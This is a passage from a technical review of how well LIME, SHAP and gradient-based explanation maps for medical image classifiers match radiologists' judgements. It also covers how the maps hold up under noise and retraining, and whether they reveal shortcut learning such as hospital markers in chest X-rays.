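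The gap varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% above it for consolidation, perhaps because consolidation has hazy edges that radiologists draw differently. The classifier detected support devices well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.163. Grad-CAM generally fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

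Chapagai and colleagues report that, on 520 of these findings, radiologists placed their chosen point inside the reference outline 89% of the time. That rate is a fairer standard for any method than a perfect match. Grad-CAM's rate was 58% on DenseNet-121 and 38% on the transformer. The study did not score LIME or SHAP in this way, so these figures don't show how far either would fall behind the radiologists.

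Saporta and colleagues also show that IoU and hit rate can conflict on a single X-ray. For one pleural effusion, the heatmap's IoU was 0.078, but its highest point was a hit. On another X-ray, a radiologist's outline of an enlarged cardiomediastinum had an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point was a miss.

### Radiologists' boxes and ratings

Rafferty and colleagues (2025) also compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 921 X-rays from VinDr-CXR. They measured how much of each box fell within the top *n*% of the map. Unlike IoU with an automatic cut-off, this measure has every method highlight the same share of the image, so none can raise its score by highlighting all of it. All three methods often missed the boxed regions.

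A radiologist with more than ten years' experience then rated maps for 60 X-rays (40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy) from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most of the LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps scored 0. They often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. On one X-ray with an obvious mass near the root of the lung, the LIME and Grad-CAM maps scored 0 and the SHAP map scored 1.

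The maps of healthy X-rays are hard to judge, because a healthy lung has no lesion to highlight and it isn't clear what a fully relevant map would look like. The researchers were also promoting a rival method that explains its output in clinical terms such as "mass" or "nodule". The radiologist gave that method top marks on every healthy X-ray, but calling a healthy scan unremarkable is much easier than marking the right pixels on it.

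*Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, compares LIME and SHAP only by example. In its main example, both methods missed a large mass in the upper right lung and marked areas outside the lung. Examples like this can't establish how often such failures happen.

In the mammogram study, two radiologists independently rated the same maps, which shows how much such ratings depend on the rater. They each gave 0 to 3 points to every LIME, RISE and SHAP map for ten mammograms, so a method could earn up to 30 points from each radiologist.

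| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 4 |
| RISE | 11 | 4 |
| SHAP | 6 | 7 |

Neither radiologist gave any map a 3. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE performed best and suggest that it did so because it does not use superpixels. But RISE's lead comes entirely from the first radiologist's scores. The second radiologist scored SHAP highest and gave RISE no more points than LIME. The radiologists gave the same score to only 17 of the 30 maps, and their scores differed by two points on three maps. Ten mammograms are too few to rank the methods, but both radiologists' totals are low enough to show that these maps matched expert opinion poorly.

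The radiologists also complained that the maps highlighted fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas, and did not capture the shape, margins or density of the mass. Better sampling might reduce the fragments, but the maps would still not capture these features. A LIME or SHAP map can show that a region mattered, but not whether its ragged edge or its brightness was the reason.

### Higher scores on brain MRI and microscope slides

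Scores can be higher than *SHAMSUL*'s on other kinds of medical image. *Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME* compared maps with experts' tumour outlines on 100 MRI scans. The mean IoU was 0.68 for Grad-CAM, 0.63 for Integrated Gradients, 0.61 for LIME and 0.60 for DeepSHAP. The difference between LIME and DeepSHAP is well within the margin of error, since the scores for individual scans had standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14.

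Scores this high also imply some agreement between the maps. A highlight with an IoU of 0.6 covers at least 60% of the outlined tumour, so two such highlights on the same scan must share at least 20% of the tumour. At an IoU of 0.2, which is more typical of the chest X-ray results, two highlights could have no pixels in common.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* found similar scores for LIME and SHAP on 2,847 patches of microscope slides. With the best of three classifiers, the mean IoU with pathologists' markings was 0.49 for an averaged form of LIME and 0.46 for SHAP, a difference that was not statistically significant. LIME on a square grid scored 0.44. Grad-CAM++ scored highest at 0.52 and the original Grad-CAM lowest at 0.38, a larger difference than that between LIME and SHAP.

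Across 15 combinations of classifier and explanation method in that study, a higher AUC went with a higher IoU (rank correlation 0.81). Alam and colleagues found no such relation across the diseases in *SHAMSUL*. The two results are compatible because the first study compares classifiers on the same task, while the second compares diseases whose abnormalities vary in size and shape as well as in how well the classifier detects them.

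### How cut-offs change the ranking

The cut-off used to compute IoU can change which method scores highest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods, including LIME but not SHAP, on 500 close-up images of skin lesions. Each map's scores ran from 0 to 1, and Aksoy computed IoU with the lesion's outline at a range of cut-offs. The table includes XRAI, which sums gradient-based scores over regions of the image.

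| Cut-off | LIME | XRAI | Grad-CAM | LIME's rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.278 | 0.186 | Fourth |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.233 | 0.127 | Second |
| 0.7 | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.067 | First |

LIME moves from fourth to first as the cut-off rises, although its own score stays the same. Aksoy attributes the constant score to superpixels, but superpixels alone would not cause it, because the weaker ones would drop out at higher cut-offs if each kept its own coefficient. The constant score suggests that Aksoy used LIME's standard display, which marks each superpixel as either in or out. If so, the ranking partly compares LIME's already thresholded map with maps that still had graded values.

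Aksoy avoids picking a single cut-off by computing the area under the curve of IoU for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI scored highest by this measure, at 0.184, followed by LIME at 0.141. The result still depends on how the pixel scores are spread. If a map has one extremely bright pixel, scaling the scores to between 0 and 1 pushes all the others towards zero, and the highlight almost vanishes at most cut-offs. Comparing the top 10% of pixels would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

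LIME's area score also rose with lesion size, from 0.061 for the smallest third of lesions (at most 7% of the image) to 0.194 for the largest third (at least 14%). Part of this increase comes from how the score is calculated, since even a map that highlighted the entire image would score at least twice as high on the large lesions. A study of enlarged hearts will therefore tend to report higher IoUs than a study of small nodules, whichever method it tests.

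The choice of cut-off does not always matter. Saporta and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs tuned to give the highest IoU on separate images, and their findings were similar to those with Otsu's method.

### Why a low IoU does not show an unfaithful map

These outlines, boxes and ratings are all used to measure plausibility, which is how closely a map matches what radiologists consider relevant. A map can score low because it misrepresents the classifier or because the classifier itself relies on different parts of the image than radiologists do. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these causes a poor match.

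A faithful map can score badly even when the classifier uses a valid sign of the disease. Suppose a radiologist outlines an entire enlarged heart, an area of 10,000 pixels. A classifier can judge the heart's width from its left and right borders alone. If a map correctly highlights 1,500 pixels along those borders, all inside the outline, its IoU is 0.15.

Tests of plausibility and faithfulness can also favour different methods. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on brain MRI. Grad-CAM concentrated its scores most strongly on the tumour. But deleting the regions LIME highlighted reduced the classifier's score slightly more than deleting those Grad-CAM highlighted, which suggests LIME was slightly better at finding what the classifier relied on. The paper still recommends Grad-CAM, partly because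 its maps are more compact and easier to interpret clinically.

*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods, including LIME and a gradient-based SHAP, to chest X-rays with confirmed findings. The gradient-based maps highlighted the heart for cardiomegaly and the edge of the lung for pneumothorax. The paper concludes that the classifier relies on relevant anatomy rather than confounders in the data. The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but a plausible map does not prove that a classifier is sound.

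A plausible map also does not mean that the prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps for correct flags were more concentrated on the chest than maps for false alarms. They used AUROC, where 0.5 means that this concentration does not help distinguish the two. For DenseNet-121, LIME scored 0.496 on the NIH images, 0.600 in Hanoi and 0.411 at Stanford, where false alarms tended to have the more plausible maps. SHAP scored 0.454 on the NIH images and 0.556 in Hanoi. For the transformer, both methods scored between 0.470 and 0.544 at every hospital. The classifiers' own confidence distinguished correct flags from false alarms better, with scores of 0.61 to 0.69.

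## How maps change when the scan or the model changes slightly

Hospitals compress scans, scanners add noise, and developers retrain classifiers. Any of these can change a map even when the diagnosis stays the same. Most measurements of these changes are for gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM. Direct tests of LIME and SHAP are scarcer and often use tabular data instead of images. In one study of chest X-rays, SHAP values depended on the random seed used to train the classifier.

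### A bound on how fast a map can change

In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed measuring input stability by the largest change in the map per unit change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

*L* measures how much the map *g*(*x*) can change when the scan *x* changes slightly. For any image *x*′ within a small distance of *x*, the distance between the two maps is divided by the distance between the two images. If noise moves the image by a distance of 2 and the map by 0.5, the ratio is 0.25. *L* is the largest such ratio, so a low value means that no small change to the scan alters the map much. A program can't try every nearby image, so it estimates *L* from a sample.

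The neuroimaging review *Explainable AI* summarises tests in which SHAP was more stable than LIME on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The tests on convolutional networks compared LIME with five other methods, not including SHAP, and only LIME did not produce acceptable results.

Sampling error may have contributed to LIME's poor result. With the figures used earlier for 1,000 masks, a coefficient typically differs by about 0.018 between two runs on the same scan. Over 60 superpixels, the two maps are then about 0.14 apart (0.018 × √60). If noise moves the image by a distance of 1, sampling error alone gives a ratio of 0.14. If noise moves it by only 0.1, the ratio is 1.4, even though the classifier is no less stable. A fair test would use the same superpixels and masks for both images, or compare the result with repeated runs on the unchanged scan.

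In tests on tabular data, neither LIME nor SHAP is consistently less sensitive to noise. *Explainability in action* (2026) added slight noise to medical records and found that SHAP was generally less sensitive than LIME when both explained a random forest. But *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* (2026) reports the reverse for another tree-based model. With 20% noise, the average deviation was 0.038 for LIME and 0.076 for TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees.

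### When the map ought to change

How much a faithful map should change depends on the explanation method. Suppose a classifier scores two opacities, A and B, and outputs the higher score. On the original scan, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.79. Slight noise swaps the scores, which leaves the output at 0.80.

A gradient-based map gives all the credit to A before the change and all of it to B afterwards. Both maps are correct, because a tiny change to the lower-scoring opacity has no effect on the output. If a hidden opacity scores 0, the Shapley values of A and B are 0.405 and 0.395 before the change and swap afterwards. LIME's coefficients equal these values when all masks are weighted equally. A gradient map can therefore be very unstable even when the LIME or SHAP map is stable.

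If noise changes the classifier's output by at most δ on every masked version of the scan, and the regions stay the same, each Shapley value can change by at most 2δ because it is an average of differences between two such outputs. The same limit applies to LIME's coefficients if all masks count equally and there is no sampling error. Gradients have no such limit, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes.

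This protection can fail if noise moves quickshift's boundaries, which changes the regions themselves. It can also fail if the model's output stays stable on the full scan but changes on masked versions, which look unlike anything in the training data.

If noise changes the predicted label, a different map does not indicate a faulty explanation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, criticise existing measures for ignoring this. Their benchmark compares maps only when the prediction stays the same.

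### Natural and deliberately chosen noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Genoa, tested ten explanation methods on medical images, but not LIME or SHAP. The images were 10,015 skin lesion images, 109,309 retinal scans and 5,856 chest X-rays of children. The study applied eight of the methods to four convolutional networks and the other two to four vision transformers.

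To test natural noise, the researchers reduced the contrast of every test image, compressed it as a JPEG or added grainy speckle. They also tested deliberately chosen noise on 100 images per method. An algorithm searched for pixel changes that would lower the scores of the map's most important pixels without changing the predicted label. The algorithm could change each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see.

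They measured the Euclidean distance between the maps and also compared them using two similarity measures that equal 1 for identical maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure. A new measure, ρ, averages each map over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels and then compares how the scores are spread over the image.

The table shows the average SSIM for four of the methods on the children's X-rays. The model was a DenseNet-121 that was 95% accurate on the unaltered images. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the scan.

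| Change to the X-ray | Accuracy after the change | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 96% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 89% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Deliberately chosen noise | Labels kept | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

In this table, Grad-CAM++ was the most robust method under natural noise, and SmoothGrad was the most robust under chosen noise. Across all the convolutional networks and measures, Repetto and colleagues rate SmoothGrad as the most robust under both kinds of noise, although Grad-CAM++ does better under natural noise if only the position of the highlights counts. On the transformers, they tested AttnLRP and LibraGrad, and AttnLRP was more robust under chosen noise. For one transformer, its SSIM on the X-rays was 0.92, compared with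 0.27 for LibraGrad. Under natural noise, LibraGrad usually had the higher ρ.

The speckle results overstate the instability of the explanations. Accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so the classifier must have changed its label on at least 22% of the X-rays, and the maps for those X-rays would be expected to change too. The contrast results are better evidence of instability, because accuracy hardly changed, yet the SSIM of Integrated Gradients was only 0.58.

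The other two measures, ρ and Euclidean distance, can be misleading. Even unrelated maps can have a fairly high ρ. If each map marks a random half of the pixels with equal scores, ρ is 0.5 before the smoothing, which raises it further. The values of about 0.6 that several methods had under JPEG compression may therefore be little better than chance. Euclidean distance depends on how large the scores are and how much of the image they cover. With lower contrast, SmoothGrad's maps were closer together than Grad-CAM++'s (8.0 against 18.3), even though SmoothGrad's SSIM was much lower.

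Two versions of SHAP may share some of this instability. GradientSHAP averages a calculation much like Integrated Gradients over many reference images, and DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT, although the averaging could reduce the instability. LIME and KernelSHAP use no gradients, so the study gives no comparable reason to expect the same behaviour from them.

### The claim of a 53% fall

The circulating claim that 10% noise makes explanations 53% less stable can't be used as evidence about LIME or SHAP because the original experiment has not been found.

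A single percentage would be of little use for describing how much the maps change, because it depends on the explanation method and the similarity measure. In the Genoa results for DenseNet-121, JPEG compression reduced the SSIM from 1 to 0.77 for Grad-CAM++, a fall of 23%, and to 0.27 for Integrated Gradients, a fall of 73%. Measured by ρ, the fall for Integrated Gradients was only 36%. All three figures come from the same images, classifier and compression.

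### Other scans and other preparation

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods on ten medical datasets, again without LIME or SHAP. They left out both chest X-ray datasets, citing class imbalance and unstable measurements. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the map under a small change to the image, without dividing by the size of the image change. A score of zero means the map did not change.

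In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the method closest to LIME and SHAP is occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes. With a ResNet-50, occlusion's sensitivity on three sets of abdominal CT slices was 0.898 for axial views, 0.742 for coronal views and 0.000 for sagittal views, according to the paper's supplement.

Such a jump between views of the same organs is suspicious. If every image scored either 0 or 1, an average of 0.742 would imply a standard deviation of √(0.742 × 0.258), or 0.44, which matches the supplement. The other averages fit the same pattern. So the maps seem to have either stayed identical or changed by the maximum amount, probably because of how the study scaled or computed them. Inferring anything about LIME or SHAP from these numbers would be unwise.

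Occlusion also had a sensitivity of zero on two datasets where the ResNet-50 gave almost every image the same label. Hiding parts of an image can hardly affect such a classifier, so the occlusion maps may be perfectly stable but would contain almost no information.

The benchmark and the Genoa study contradict each other on SmoothGrad, although both tested it on a ResNet-50 with the same collection of skin images. SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients in the Genoa study but less stable in the benchmark, where its sensitivity was 0.42 against 0.33 for Integrated Gradients. Differences in the networks' training, the noise applied or the measures used could explain this. SmoothGrad also adds its own random noise, which may contribute. If a test draws new noise for each map, it counts variation between runs as a response to the altered image, a problem that also affects LIME.

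A method's faithfulness was not a reliable guide to its stability either. For a vision transformer tested on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM and a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients tied for the best average rank, but their sensitivities were 0.40 and 0.15, respectively.

Software may also resample a CT scan or alter its displayed range of densities before the scan reaches the classifier. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *XIME3D*, tested ten explanation methods on CT volumes prepared in five ways, with more than 300 experimental configurations. Integrated Gradients and Blur Integrated Gradients gave the most consistent explanations and followed the model most closely. SmoothGrad and a related method, VarGrad, responded less to the model's behaviour.

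Those findings concern gradient-based methods, but the way a scan is prepared could also affect LIME, through both its superpixels and the classifier. Changing the density range alters the differences in brightness between pixels, and resampling alters the distances between them, so quickshift could put the same tumour in a different superpixel.

### Training the same network again

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the images. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore reach similar accuracy in different ways.

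An early study by Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight gradient-based methods on chest X-rays, but not LIME or SHAP. It called a method repeatable if it gave similar maps for separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducible if it gave similar maps for networks of different designs. According to the summary in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), XRAI was the most repeatable method on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121, and reproducibility was consistently low.

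Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, did test SHAP. They used 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for edema and trained DenseNet-121 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The networks were about 75% accurate. To compare two of them, the researchers trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell from a SHAP map which network it explained. If *M* is the accuracy of these guesses, the consistency of the maps is

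C = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5|

A consistency of 1 means the logistic regression identified the right network no better than chance, and 0 means it did so every time. Consistency was 0.33 for SHAP, meaning the regression was right about 83% of the time, and 0.20 for Integrated Gradients across seeds. When Watson and colleagues plotted the differences between SHAP maps, some were in the lungs and heart and others in the image background.

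The consistency measure shows that retraining leaves a detectable trace in SHAP maps, but not how large that trace is. If one network always gave a certain pixel a slightly higher score, the logistic regression could identify that network every time, even if a radiologist could see no difference. A consistency of 0.33 therefore does not mean that the maps had a third of their highlights in common.

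Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to randomness in training, not to SHAP. They note that support vector machines, an older type of model with much less randomness in training, had a consistency of 0.94, while convolutional networks scored below 0.1 on the same data. That comparison used handwritten digits, not X-rays. Their explanation is plausible, but part of the difference between maps is unavoidable because SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a baseline. If two networks with the same baseline assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to the same X-ray, their SHAP maps must differ. Watson and colleagues did not limit their X-ray comparison to images for which the networks' outputs matched.

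### Before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting studied a more controlled change. They trained three networks, already pretrained on everyday photographs, to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They first trained only the final layer, then fine-tuned all the layers, after which each network had an AUC above 0.99.

The study compared each network's maps from before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows the mean IoU between each network's two maps. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM, and the study did not test LIME or SHAP.

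| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 produces the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable must name the explanation method.

The reversal is less solid than these averages suggest. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for about 53% of each score despite making up 4% of the test images. If every X-ray counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the paper's appendix describes as negligible. By class, the two networks switch order between methods only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 leads with both methods for normal and COVID-19 X-rays, and InceptionV3 leads with both for tuberculosis and lung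 opacity.

The broader conclusion still holds, because the choice of method clearly matters for InceptionV3. On COVID-19 X-rays, its IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

A low IoU here may reflect a change in the network rather than a fault in the explanation. Fine-tuning changed every layer and raised InceptionV3's F1 score from 0.767 to 0.965. The comparison includes only correctly classified X-rays, so the label stayed the same, but the network may have used different parts of the image to predict it. Tests that randomise a network's weights rely on the same principle, that a faithful map should change when the network does.

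In the study, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two close relatives of Grad-CAM, can disagree about which network is more stable, so a Grad-CAM result is poor grounds for saying that a network's LIME or SHAP maps are stable. LIME and SHAP maps could also change by a quite different amount from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ use a network's internal layers, which can change while its outputs stay the same. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs for every masked scan will get identical maps if the masks are the same.

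A hospital that updates its classifier can compare the old and new versions directly by running both on the same masked images, with the same regions and fill. For both LIME and KernelSHAP, the difference between the two maps then equals the map the method would produce for the difference between the two outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.02 on any masked version of a scan, no region's exact Shapley value can differ by more than 0.04. If a region's value does differ by more than that, the outputs must differ by more than 0.02 on at least one masked version, even if both versions of the classifier give the same probability for the complete scan.

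## When the highlighted region is wrong: the classifier or the explanation

A map that highlights a patient's shoulder or a hospital's label may misrepresent a classifier that relies on the lungs. It may also correctly show that the classifier uses a shortcut. Both faults can produce the same map, so the map alone can't distinguish them. In *SHAMSUL*, LIME and SHAP marked the left shoulder, and it is unresolved which fault was responsible.

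De Vries and colleagues describe another example from CT. LRP maps of a classifier for abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) highlighted the vertebrae in patients with and without the condition. The review lists four possible reasons: a biased classifier, training that had not converged, a real association between the vertebrae and the diagnosis in the data, or a fault in LRP. Retraining might fix the first three but would not fix a fault in LRP.

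Some studies assume the explanation map is correct without testing it. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses LIME on lung CT to examine whether misclassification is associated with attention outside the lung. Even a clear association could mean either that the classifier relied on regions outside the lung when it made errors, or that LIME may be less accurate on the scans that confuse the classifier.

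### How a hospital's identity became a shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. A classifier trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, where ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana University, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.815.

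These figures suggest a shortcut but don't prove one, because the hospitals' patients and labelling methods also differed. The researchers therefore assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
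|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the two rates grew, the classifier did better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the individual figures in the last column are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier used a shortcut.

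Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia classifier, to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Class activation maps of this network, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because these maps explain the hospital network, they show that a token can reveal the hospital, not that the pneumonia classifier relied on tokens. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) blurs this distinction when it cites the study as an example of a pneumonia classifier using a hospital's stamp.

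The network could recognize NIH X-rays without the tokens. On average, 36 of the 49 areas in a map were each enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Other clues came from the equipment. Two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

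### From a suspicious map to an edited scan

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) relied more on explanation maps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained classifiers in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19. In one dataset, the 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. On X-rays from Spain, the classifiers lost half their predictive performance.

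The study made its maps with GradientSHAP's calculation, using COVID-negative training scans as the reference images, so it is evidence about only one version of SHAP. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the image edges and the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether these highlighted regions affected the classifier's predictions. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the change in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 99.99%. Only four of the random swaps raised them more. The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, more than with any random swap. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the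 top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised its log odds by 6.57.

These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the model relied on the markers in those cases, but not how much it relies on them on average. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it does so for any image containing the watermark. Supporting that claim requires repeating the edit on many scans.

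An edit of this kind can separate the two faults, as the table shows for a hospital's marker.

| | Changing the marker changes the output | Changing the marker has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the marker | The classifier uses a shortcut, and the map reveals it | The map is probably wrong, unless another feature carries the same information |
| The map does not highlight it | The classifier uses a shortcut, and the map misses it | There is no sign of a problem with this marker |

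Editing has limits too. A pasted marker leaves seams that the classifier may respond to, so the comparison with random patches matters. Editing also tests only features that somebody already suspects. To find others, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to alter images until a second network can't distinguish them from real ones. They used it to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. The network changed the density of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also changed side markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label, but several features had changed at once, so this alone did not show which one was responsible.

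### Deleting the marked regions

Deletion tests, such as the one by Petsiuk and colleagues, don't require a guess about which feature the classifier used. If hiding the highest-scoring regions lowers the probability much more than hiding random regions of the same size, the classifier probably used something in the highest-scoring regions. Part of the drop may occur because the fill that replaces them looks unlike the training images.

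If covering the highlighted region doesn't change the predicted probability, the result is harder to interpret, because the map may be wrong or the rest of the scan may carry the same information. For example, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Covering the metal token in the image would probably have changed little, because the network could also identify the hospital from most other areas.

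Saturation is another possible reason. A classifier adds up evidence on an unbounded scale, such as log odds, and then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Near 0 or 1, a large change in evidence barely changes the probability. Suppose that hiding a patch of pneumonia lowers the log odds by 3. A probability of 0.87 would fall to 0.25, but a probability of 0.9999 would fall only to 0.998. The patch contributed equally in both cases, but a deletion test based on probabilities gives the map a score of 0.62 in the first and 0.002 in the second.

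Measuring log odds, as DeGrave and colleagues did, avoids saturation but not the problem of duplicated information. Saturation can also affect LIME and SHAP if they explain probabilities, because a region that barely changes the probability gets a small score.

Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) encountered saturation in *Hallucinating Health*. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 50 and 1,000 children's chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. They then scored Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP maps by hiding the pixels each map scored highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell.

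| Training images | Confidence | Grad-CAM faithfulness | GradientSHAP faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9922 | 0.0064 | −0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.9976 | 0.0269 | −0.0021 |
| 200 | 0.9991 | 0.0028 | −0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |

Sharma and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that explanations become unfaithful when training data are scarce. Every score is close to zero, and Grad-CAM's scores are higher with 50 or 100 images than with 1,000. They write that at a confidence of 0.9999 the score will be near zero "regardless of explanation quality".

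The methods are also unclear. The paper describes GradientSHAP's reference image as all zeros in one place and as random noise in another. LIME has no scores in the table and appears only in plots, one of them for a single X-ray. That plot starts at a confidence of about 0.24 and another starts at about 0.55, although the table lists no confidence below 0.99. A classifier with two labels always gives its predicted label at least 0.5, so 0.24 can't be its confidence in the label it predicted.

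The paper's broader claim is about "hallucinated" explanations, which it defines as maps that highlight features unrelated to the disease, such as image borders, while confidence is above 0.95. This definition doesn't separate classifier faults from explanation faults, because if a classifier relies on the border of the X-ray, a faithful map counts as hallucinated. The experiment had no known shortcut to check the maps against, so it can't show whether the classifier or the explanation was responsible. Shortcuts can also occur with large datasets, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

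### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can give a classifier a known fault by adding a shortcut to its training data. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran the most direct test of LIME and SHAP on X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert images, and added one of three artefacts to up to 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the bottom.

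Each map's score was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the map's top 10%, so a random map would score about 0.10. The evaluation included only test images where adding the artefact flipped the predicted label, so the classifier certainly relied on it.

SHAP's partition explainer did best of the five post-hoc methods, which also included LIME and Grad-CAM. It detected the tag extremely well but did poorly on the lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that one of SHAP's rectangular regions can cover a small tag completely. A thin line down the whole X-ray crosses many of these rectangles, which contain mostly ordinary tissue. They recommend SHAP for checking an existing classifier for shortcuts, which seems reasonable for small, compact markers. The study gives less support to LIME, which Telnoff and colleagues also found could obscure printed codes on documents. However, the study's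 score ignores highlights outside the artefact, so a map that marks the tag and several irrelevant ribs can still get full marks.

Results for LIME were more encouraging in an earlier test, which used photographs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. A classifier trained on these images was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone. The mean SSIM between the explanations and an ideal map that marks only the background was 0.59 for LIME and 0.58 for KernelSHAP, not far below the best method's 0.70. A background covers much more of an image than a hospital's marker does, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method would highlight small text on an X-ray.

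The same study found that maps did not reveal when training images had been mislabelled. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a classifier trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with SSIMs between 0.73 and 0.99.

### When nobody knows what to look for

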